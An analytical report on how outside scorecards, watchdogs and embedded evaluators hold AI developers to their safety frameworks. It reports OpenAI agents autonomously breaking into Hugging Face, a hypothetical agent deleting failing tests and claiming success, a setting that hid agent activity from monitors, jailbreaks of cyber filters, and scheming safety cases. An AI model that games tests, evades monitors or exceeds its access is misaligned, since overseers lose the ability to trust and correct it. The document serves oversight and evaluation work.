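Readers can't measure how much the panellists agreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and not every panellist graded every domain. A C could come from three panellists who all gave a C, or from an A, a C and an F. Confidentiality protects panellists from pressure by the companies, but the institute could still publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without naming anyone.

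### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The study of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised to publish one after the 2024 Seoul summit. They ignored all other material, including system cards and research papers, because they see a framework as a formal commitment and a paper as a record of what a company did once.

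They took their 65 criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal, which adapts risk management from nuclear power, aviation and banking to AI. The criteria fall into four groups, and each group makes up a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and what measurements would show that a model has become too dangerous.
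- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards and continued monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks.

The researchers score each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 50% if it addresses it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% only if its treatment is exemplary. Saying the company "will" do something scores higher than saying it "may consider" it. The researchers then average the scores, giving more weight to criteria they consider more important.

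Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The study left out six other companies, including Mistral, that had committed to publishing a framework but hadn't done so. Scoring each of them zero would lower the median to 13.5%.

None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so all scored 0% on that criterion. METR's experience with vetoes and approval rights suggests that this gap matters in practice. Seven companies also scored 0% on internal audit, and only Anthropic had a dedicated executive in charge of the risks its framework covers.

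### From a sentence to a score

One criterion is whether a framework states, at least in words, the most risk the company will accept in each area of danger. A company might give a number of deaths for biological weapons and a sum of money for cyberattacks, or describe a scenario.

Meta's framework got the highest score, 75%. It lists the catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50%. It set a level for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism) but none for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10%. It referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and declined to set a level for misaligned models.

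A related criterion scores companies on whether they combine the size of a harm with its probability, and none got more than 10%. OpenAI, for example, specifies how large a harm must be to count as severe, but not what chance of such harm it would accept. Other criteria cover whether companies took outside advice when they set their limits, and almost all companies scored zero. Including all these criteria lowers Meta's 75% to 22% for setting a limit on risk. Meta gets 27% for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole, and 21% overall.

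Meta's 75% looks generous, because its framework names outcomes to prevent without stating how much risk of them the company would accept. Two judges who disagreed widely about how much risk is acceptable could both endorse the text. Still, the gap between the two scores reflects a real difference, since Meta's framework specifies which outcomes count as catastrophic and Google DeepMind's does not.

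Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a promise exists, not whether it is any good. None of the twelve real companies scored more than 10% for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, so Larkfield, the invented developer, would probably beat them all with its rule that a filter must block at least 95% of harmful requests. Yet Larkfield met that target with a filter that a persistent user might well get past.

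### The rules of older industries

The researchers call their criteria "an aspirational benchmark." They accept that nuclear operators and airlines had decades to develop their practices, and that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. They chose a demanding standard anyway because regulators, investors and the public may expect AI companies to provide the same assurance as other dangerous industries. They add that AI companies may not be able to learn from accidents as those industries did, because some possible harms are irreversible.

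They also calculated a "peer ceiling", which compares the companies with each other rather than with reactors. They took the highest score any company achieved on each of the 65 criteria and combined those scores using the usual weights. Suppose there were only two criteria, weighted equally, and Larkfield scored 75% for its thresholds and 10% for outside audits, while a competitor scored 25% and 90%. Their averages would be 42.5% and 57.5%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would get 82.5%. For the real companies, the ceiling is 51%, nearly three times the median score.

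The ceiling answers the objection better in some areas than in others:

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies can score well on governance without any advance in the science of AI, because they can already adopt board committees, risk officers and auditors. Google DeepMind therefore can't attribute its 11% governance score to the field being young. The objection is stronger for risk analysis, where the best parts of all twelve frameworks combined score only 28%. The researchers suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. That is true of estimating the chance of an attack, but a company can say what chance it would accept without new science.

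The 51% calls for caution. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five the researchers consider most advanced. Such a company can easily promise a great deal, because it may never build a model dangerous enough to test the promise. Taking the best of twelve scores also tends to select any that the scorers set too high by mistake. Companies have been willing to write down the promises behind this ceiling, but it doesn't show that any one company could keep them all at once.

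### How far to trust a one-point lead

One researcher initially scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then checked all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This improves consistency but doesn't measure agreement, which would require at least two people to score the same framework without seeing each other's marks.

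The team's main defence is that it published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so anyone who disagrees with a score can check the quotation it was based on. The Index's panellists give one letter grade for a whole domain and don't have to justify it. The framework study is therefore much easier to challenge, which makes it the better piece of work in this respect.

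The paper also reports some governance scores inconsistently. Its results table gives OpenAI 35%, but its discussion gives 39%. For G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, the two figures are 38% and 42%. With 39% for governance, OpenAI would tie with Anthropic for the top overall score. Without the governance category, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. Anthropic's one-point overall lead therefore means very little, but these discrepancies are far too small to explain the gap between Anthropic at 34% and Cohere at 8%.

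G42's score raises a different problem. The company came third, with 24%, and SaferAI had helped to write its framework, which the researchers disclose in footnotes. Even with fair scoring, a framework written with SaferAI's help would be unlikely to do badly on criteria that SaferAI devised. Using an outside scorer for G42 alone would have removed the doubt.

### Promises and practice

The two scorecards overlap on five companies:

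| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |

Both scorecards rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the institute took the indicators for its frameworks domain from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence to prepare its own. The institute's panel did the grading, however.

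SaferAI's researchers and the Index's panellists both assessed version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The researchers gave it 33%, which sounds like a clear failure, and the panellists gave it a C+, which sounds passable. The researchers compared the text with the rules of older industries, whereas the panellists applied their own sense of what an AI company ought to do. A reader who knows only one of the scores could therefore misjudge how the other group saw OpenAI.

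The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained the pause pledge, while the panel read the April 2026 version, which had dropped it. Anthropic's 34% in the study is therefore not a judgement on its current policy.

Meta scores above Google DeepMind in the study by Stelling and colleagues but below it in the Index. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's higher score to its firmer promises about monitoring its models and analysing how harm could happen, where Google DeepMind often wrote "may" or "if deemed necessary". The Index also covers research, testing and openness, where Google DeepMind is well ahead. Both results can be correct, and Meta's one-point lead in the study is not strong evidence that it was doing better.

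xAI is the clearest example of how the two can diverge. It earned some good marks for its promises, including 75% for committing to tell the public about risks. But the researchers point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card, despite having promised to share its test results. A study of promises can't subtract marks for breaking them. The Index can, at least when someone outside the company notices.

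Neither scorecard settles whether a particular release was safe enough. The panel came closer because it read about tests of specific models, but it didn't repeat those tests or see what the safety staff had advised.

### What companies have changed

Scorecards are supposed to change companies' behavior by embarrassing them. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them. There is little evidence that companies have responded to these two scorecards.

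Google DeepMind's framework doesn't mention how employees can report concerns, but the company shared its internal whistleblowing policy with the Future of Life Institute in response to the survey. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework in April 2026. The institute notes that European and American legal deadlines were approaching, and that Meta's attitude to AI risks had shifted after a change of leadership. Either could explain the improvement, so the Index may not have influenced it.

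xAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, lost marks for changes they made to their frameworks while SaferAI's team was working. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards. By August, it had removed that commitment and said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw its framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The researchers found no clear justification for these changes.

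The institute also reports that companies still describe thresholds in words, which it has criticised since earlier editions. xAI, which dropped from fourth place to seventh, may have even less reason to answer the next survey, because a company that expects a failing grade loses little by staying silent, particularly if its customers don't choose a model by its safety record.

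## Watchdogs and commentators who hold developers to their own words

Watchdogs usually check whether a company kept one particular promise in one particular release, while scorecards grade many practices at once. The Midas Project, founded by Tyler Johnston, runs Watchtower, a dashboard that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. Some people do similar work on their own, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who discussed the state of AI testing on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2025).

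Watchdogs start by collecting developers' promises. When a company releases a model, they check the system card for any test or safeguard that the company's framework requires but the card doesn't report. They then ask the company to explain the omission, publish it, and try to interest journalists or officials. Officials sometimes respond, as in 2025, when a group of British parliamentarians complained publicly that Google had been late with its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

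Commentators also compare new policies with old ones, because companies don't always announce what they have removed. OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the site AI Lab Watch, pointed out that the first version had promised independent audits of OpenAI's test results. According to the post, OpenAI had ignored that promise, and version 2 replaced it with a weaker one. Mowshowitz also compared the two versions in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He quoted the old Critical threshold for persuasion, which described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, and argued that OpenAI couldn't leave such a danger for society to deal with.

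Outsiders can check a promise most easily when it contains a number. xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, so even a numerical limit left room to argue about which models it covered. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%, but that score can't show whether xAI made the model more honest or merely better at the test.

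### The clause OpenAI called ambiguous

OpenAI's promise about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released on 5 February 2026, was harder to check. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model had reached that threshold, but couldn't rule it out.

The disputed clause is in a table in version 2 of the OpenAI framework. One column describes the risk from a High model, and the next requires protections against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. But the risk column says that a model able to get around OpenAI's monitoring could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without a person directing it.

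The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally and argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating required safeguards that OpenAI did not appear to have in place. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI came close to conceding that it lacked them. It monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the kind of Safeguards Report that internal deployment would call for.

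OpenAI denied that it needed the safeguards. It said in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had always meant the requirement to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. It promised to make this clearer in future versions. A spokesperson said in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) that the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

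The framework's text gives some support to OpenAI's reading. It calls its safeguards "risk-specific", and the only risk it gives as a reason for this one involves autonomy. The AI Lab Watch post also supports OpenAI. Ten months before the dispute, its summary of the framework said that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards and called the text unclear on the role of autonomy. AI Lab Watch was highly critical of OpenAI in the post, so it had no reason to make excuses for the company.

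However, an appendix to the framework supports the watchdog's reading. It lists five claims a company can use to show that it has dealt with the misalignment risk, and the first is that the model can't act autonomously. If the requirement covered only models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could not make that claim about any of them. The appendix makes more sense if every model with a High cyber rating needs the safeguards and OpenAI can meet the requirement by proving that a given model isn't autonomous.

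The wording is therefore ambiguous, as OpenAI says, but the Midas Project has the better reading.

### How far GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone

Even under OpenAI's reading, someone still has to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Under the appendix, OpenAI is expected to do this by testing for it. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and had relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks.

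The other evidence is mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, supports OpenAI. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios in a test of multi-stage cyberattacks. It often found a plausible way in, but then lost track of its plan or failed to adapt when an assumption proved wrong. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

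These results can all be right. A model might spend a day hunting for one bug and still be unable to run a whole attack, which is closer to what the framework means by long-range autonomy. OpenAI may well have been correct about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it treated cyber ability and autonomy inconsistently. It cautiously assumed that the model had High cyber ability because it couldn't rule that out, yet it assumed that the model lacked autonomy although it had no good test for autonomy. The second assumption spared OpenAI from having to produce safeguards that it didn't have.

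Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thought the clause was unambiguous and that OpenAI had broken it. His fallback argument was that, even on OpenAI's reading, a company that can't rule out a dangerous ability has to act as if the model has it. He praised OpenAI for applying this principle to cybersecurity. He slightly overstated OpenAI's admission, since the company had conceded that its tests were poor, not that the model might be autonomous. This makes little difference to his argument, because a company with poor tests can't rule much out.

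Mowshowitz reports that Adler investigated separately and found OpenAI's explanations unconvincing. Gallagher adds that Adler, too, concluded that the language wasn't ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed. The three critics' agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all relied on the same few lines of text and none could see the internal tests.

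The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had also broken California's SB 53, a law that requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. On 10 February, the state Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When Nolan wrote about the dispute again in July, she mentioned no ruling or fine.

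### The same clause after the Hugging Face breach

Nolan returned to the subject because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Johnston told her that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked, "where are the safeguards now". She reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) that the models had worked independently for days.

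The breach makes OpenAI's reading of the clause much less useful to the company, though it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from five months earlier. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High in cybersecurity. If Sol also had long-range autonomy, the clause required misalignment safeguards on either reading. In August, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring every use of GPT-6 Astra as an agent, including in training, and that its monitors could trigger a response to interrupt risky activity. This is much closer than monitoring after the fact to what the Midas Project had asked for in February. But the breach is a more likely cause than the February criticism, because OpenAI had rejected that criticism.

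The breach also started an argument about the framework's Critical cyber threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to have reached it, though Johnston conceded that the wording left room for doubt. A model can reach the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, and it wasn't clear that the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough.

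Under the framework's second test, which doesn't mention severity, a model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The argument would then be about whether the strategy was new and how well protected Hugging Face was. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, said that if the attack fell short of Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. His demand is reasonable, because outsiders can do little to hold a company to a limit they can't apply even to a real attack.

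### Google's update to Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, a week after OpenAI's release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning before it answers. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

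The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch.

The first reply doesn't answer the question, because the promise, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much better the system performs, and an old model can perform much better with more time to think or better tools. The comparison of scores is also imperfect. The lower score belongs to Gemini 3 Pro, not the previous version of Deep Think, so the comparison doesn't show how much the February update added. A high score on puzzles also doesn't mean the system has become better at, say, designing a pathogen, but new evaluations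 would test for that.

The second reply is a better defence. If Google did run further tests, it may have kept the promise, because the quoted words require evaluations but not their publication. Outsiders had no way to check. Mowshowitz called it "rather unacceptable" that Google had released the update with no discussion of safety. That complaint is about openness, and it would be fair even if Google had tested the system thoroughly.

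A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, Google's first reply was false and the public had used an unannounced model for seven days. The timing suggests this but doesn't prove it. Google could have settled the matter by saying which model Deep Think was using and publishing the date and results of the extra tests.

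### Cheap, fast and limited to the text

Checking companies against their own published documents has advantages over the reviews that companies invite. It can be fast. Five days after GPT-5.3-Codex was released, OpenAI had to defend itself in a news story. The Midas Project signed no nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI couldn't veto what it wrote, whereas Anthropic could veto what METR wrote in its 2026 reviews. A small group can also watch many companies at once, including those that would never let an evaluator in. Readers can look up the clause a group cites instead of trusting the group, which matters because the Midas Project and Encode campaign for stricter rules and are more likely to look for breaches than for promises kept.

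But watchdogs can read a system card only after the company publishes it, usually on the day of release. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released. For GPT-5.3-Codex, even a ruling on release day would have come late, because the disputed safeguards applied to OpenAI's internal use of the model, which had already begun.

Watchdogs also depend on a company's own account of what its models can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, has said that the policy's rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. OpenAI's finding on autonomy was a judgement of this kind, and although it clearly suited the company, outside readers can't tell whether such pressure affected it.

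Checking developers against their own words tests only whether they kept to them. The OpenAI system card for GPT-5.3-Codex also reported that testers had found six ways to get past one of its main cyber filters on all six sample requests. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a single message that, with up to 200 tries per request, worked on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. OpenAI decided that the six methods need not delay the release, partly because it had other protections, and they broke no limit in its framework. The public can probably learn more about whether the safeguards were adequate from these results than from the meaning of "in conjunction with". Mowshowitz criticised them at length, but he had to rely on his own view of acceptable risk.

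A company can also avoid accusations by promising less. If Larkfield, the invented developer, replaced its 95% target for blocking harmful requests with a promise of "appropriate filtering", nobody could show that it had broken its word. Mowshowitz saw this problem in the OpenAI case. He thought it was right to hold the company to its framework, but that doing so also punished OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them.

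Laws and watchdogs both give a company a reason to keep its promises modest. Anthropic may already have done so in response to SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them.

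Gallagher concludes that companies shouldn't write the standards they are judged by. She also reports the opposing view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 leaves the details to companies, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. If Ball is right, companies will keep writing their own rules for some time, and watchdogs will need to challenge weak promises as well as broken ones. Vague promises are harder to turn into news. The Midas Project could tell a reporter that OpenAI had broken its own rule, and perhaps a law, but it couldn't say that about a company that had written "appropriate" instead of a number.

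## The rules assessors have proposed for themselves

Anyone can check the Midas Project's accusations by reading the clause it quotes. A verdict from an assessor who has worked inside a company is harder to check because it is based on logs, interviews and unreleased models that readers will never see. Readers have to trust the assessor, and lawmakers have only begun to consider which assessors deserve that trust. Assessors and the researchers close to them have therefore started writing rules for their own work.

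Assessors have a stake in the rules they propose. Rules that demand deep access create more work for them, and rules that demand rare expertise protect the organisations that already have it. But the rules also restrict what assessors may accept from the companies they judge, and some existing arrangements would violate those restrictions.

### Five conditions for working inside a company

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and several rivals spoke in favour of embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, set out what would make such work credible. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want all developers of the most advanced AI to meet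 at least these conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and they disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them anything that depends on what they find.
2. Each company hosts several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
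3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, when reasonable methods lead to unflattering findings. Their funding has to survive such findings too.
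5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Sensitive data about customers is an exception.

Earlier arrangements would fail the third condition. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews in 2026, and OpenAI could remove nearly any non-public fact from the outside report on the Hugging Face attack.

Other conditions are harder to apply because the signatories don't define the main terms, such as "significant." Suppose a consultancy with $60 billion in yearly revenue earns $50 million of it from Larkfield, the invented developer. That is less than 0.1% of the firm's revenue, so the firm could call the business insignificant, but the partner who manages the Larkfield account may owe their career to it. "Significant" is as hard to apply as the thresholds that safety frameworks state in words.

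The signatories say that conditions like theirs should be standardised and enforceable, and offer AEF-1, an existing set of terms, as an example. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, and says that METR staff contributed to it. The letter lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and work by two other assessors, Transluce and SecureBio, among the early cases of adoption.

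Any company in the pilot behind METR's report could have withdrawn without explanation, so either AEF-1 permits this or METR adopted only part of AEF-1. Either way, a reader who sees that an assessment follows AEF-1 still needs to check the assessment's terms.

### How much confidence a verdict deserves

Two assessors can both find no serious problem even though one checked much more than the other. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit's conclusions.

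| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mostly about one system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, with a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still less on trust, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
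| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor needs more evidence as the level and scope of the audit increase. This evidence can include the internal workings of models, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The computing records can show whether the company has trained a model it hasn't mentioned.

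At AAL-1, an auditor could test Larkfield's released model, read the documents Larkfield supplied, and report that the filter works. At AAL-2, the auditor would also examine how Larkfield uses models internally, including the agents on its half-monitored servers. The auditor could rule out that Larkfield had hidden a stronger model only at AAL-4. Since nobody can yet do AAL-4 work, no current verdict on a developer can fully rule out deception, as METR has admitted of its own reviews.

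Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when one of them stops holding. If an audit of Larkfield's filter assumed a particular version of the model, an update ten days later would void the audit's conclusion. This is a good rule because companies keep changing their models, but someone has to notice when an assumption fails, and usually only the company can.

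An assessor that assigns a level to its own work has a reason to choose the higher one, and so does the company that hosted it, so someone else should check the labels.

### Seven choices before the evaluators arrive

The most detailed proposal comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an assessment: what the evaluators may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern the work, what they publish, and whom they tell about a serious problem.

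The assessors' recommended scope starts with a company's internal use of AI. Evaluators would examine whether monitoring catches harmful behaviour by agents, whether the agents can get around their restrictions, and whether the models stay aligned throughout training and use. They would test live systems, question staff and read internal records, then compare the findings from each. The company would grant further requests unless it gave the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

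METR's pilot at Anthropic supports the case for testing live systems. METR found that changing a single setting could make agents' activity look like something the monitors didn't cover, a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A review of Anthropic's documents would probably have missed it.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence to a fixed visit, because a company's models and safeguards can change soon after the evaluators leave. They point to American nuclear regulators, who station at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and to bank regulators, who keep staff on site at the largest banks. They accept periodic visits as a stopgap where evaluators can't stay, with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes. Visits made only when the developer wants them are the weakest option, since a developer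 may invite scrutiny when it expects to do well.

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may become reluctant to embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having colleagues outside the company check their findings. The risk is already relevant to METR, which reviewed sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in October and November. These were its fourth and fifth published reviews of the company's risk arguments in about a year. But familiarity also makes METR better at the work, and a replacement team would spend months learning what METR already knows.

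Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a competitor. The paper proposes a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners face a similar rule and must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. If the rule is strong enough, evaluators might pose less of a risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to join a rival without waiting.

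The paper is less consistent about whether a company may stop publication. When discussing developers' fears about their reputations, it suggests that an exit clause could let them withdraw before findings are published. Later it says the priority should be guarantees that developers can't block publication. An exit clause might persuade a nervous company to join a pilot, but it would be most useful to a company with something to hide, so the later position is better.

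### Where the proposals differ

| | AI Evaluator Forum | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership, control or other significant business | Disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods in both directions | Disclosure of conflicts, and no significant commercial ties |
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff doing comparable work | In proportion to the audit's scope and assurance level | Equal to that of comparable staff, with reasons for any refusal |
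| Publication | Findings and evidence, after limited redactions | Full report for the board and executives, with a summary or redacted version for outsiders | Detailed public report at least every quarter |
| Escalation | Direct line to the board | Full report to regulators in some cases | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government |
| Payment | None that depends on findings, and funding that survives bad ones | Urgent search for alternatives to payment by the audited company | None that depends on findings |

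The proposed rules differ most on publication. An auditor following Brundage and colleagues could give Larkfield's board 80 pages and the public four. That works when readers mainly want a reliable conclusion, as readers of company accounts do. It works less well for AI safety at present because there are no agreed criteria for interpreting the conclusion, so outsiders need the evidence to judge it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also treats full disclosure as the default, with exceptions for details that could help someone cause harm or spoil a test.

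Neither the letter nor the GovAI paper proposes giving evaluators the power to stop a release. Charnock and colleagues would eventually let evaluators take the most serious unresolved concerns to government, but they expect this to be difficult while companies take part voluntarily. An evaluator who found something alarming at Larkfield could tell the safety chief, then the board, and then, as far as the redactions allowed, the public.

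The areas of agreement are weaker evidence than they seem, because people who have worked together on the same problem tend to reach the same answers. Four of the eight people who wrote the GovAI paper also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and two of those four, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, signed the open letter.

Bodies less closely tied to the assessors have been less demanding. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, says outside assessment can complement a company's internal process "where appropriate". The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union that focuses on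 the science of testing.

### Testing claims or searching for trouble

Apollo Research, an assessor that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September 2026. Under these principles, the developer makes a safety case, and the evaluator tries to verify or refute the claims the case depends on, then reports the result publicly. A day later, Apollo said that every safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions, must make four claims.

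Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo is testing in a pilot at OpenAI: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model can't verify the first claim, and proposes assessments that cover earlier versions of the model, its training tasks and reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A model might behave badly halfway through training and then learn to behave well only when it recognises a test, and earlier versions could reveal that change. In May 2026, Apollo Research also asked for access to models' internal workings, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

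METR's approach gives the evaluator more freedom to decide what to look for. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI plan that divides METR's work into two parts. The first is an alignment assessment, in which METR looks for misbehaviour in a large training run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. Its access includes samples of earlier versions of the model, records of what the model did in training and testing, and the monitoring records for that run. In the second part, METR tests the monitors by trying to get harmful activity past them. For this part, OpenAI refers to METR's 14 October proposal for control assessments. Control here means how well monitoring and restrictions can stop a model that tries to cause harm.

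The two methods could produce different reports from the same discovery. Suppose Larkfield's agents complete 40,000 programming tasks in a month, and an evaluator reads a random sample of 400. In 12 of them, or 3%, the agent deleted a test that its program kept failing and declared the task finished. Each agent disclosed the deletion in its final summary, but nobody at Larkfield read the summaries, and the monitor flagged none of the 12.

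An evaluator checking Apollo's four claims would first ask whether this was subversion. It probably wasn't, because the agents hid nothing. The claim about internal use would still hold, at least for the sampled tasks, and the claim about detectable reasoning would gain some support. The evaluator might conclude that the evidence was consistent with Larkfield's safety case and mention the deleted tests as a side issue.

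An evaluator using METR's method would probably report the deleted tests first, because deleting them was misbehaviour, it may have affected about 1,200 tasks that month, and Larkfield's monitor missed every case in the sample. The evaluator would recommend fixing the monitor and finding out whether training had rewarded this kind of cheating.

Both reports would be accurate, but the Apollo-style report would reassure a customer more than the METR-style one. METR's method is better at finding problems that nobody thought to make a claim about, but an evaluator using it might spend four months on cheating and never examine whether training rewarded subversion. Apollo's list makes that question hard to skip. A fixed list also helps readers compare companies. Because Apollo specifies which claims a safety case must make, a developer can't choose only the ones it expects to pass, which reduces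 the usual danger of letting the developer frame the argument.

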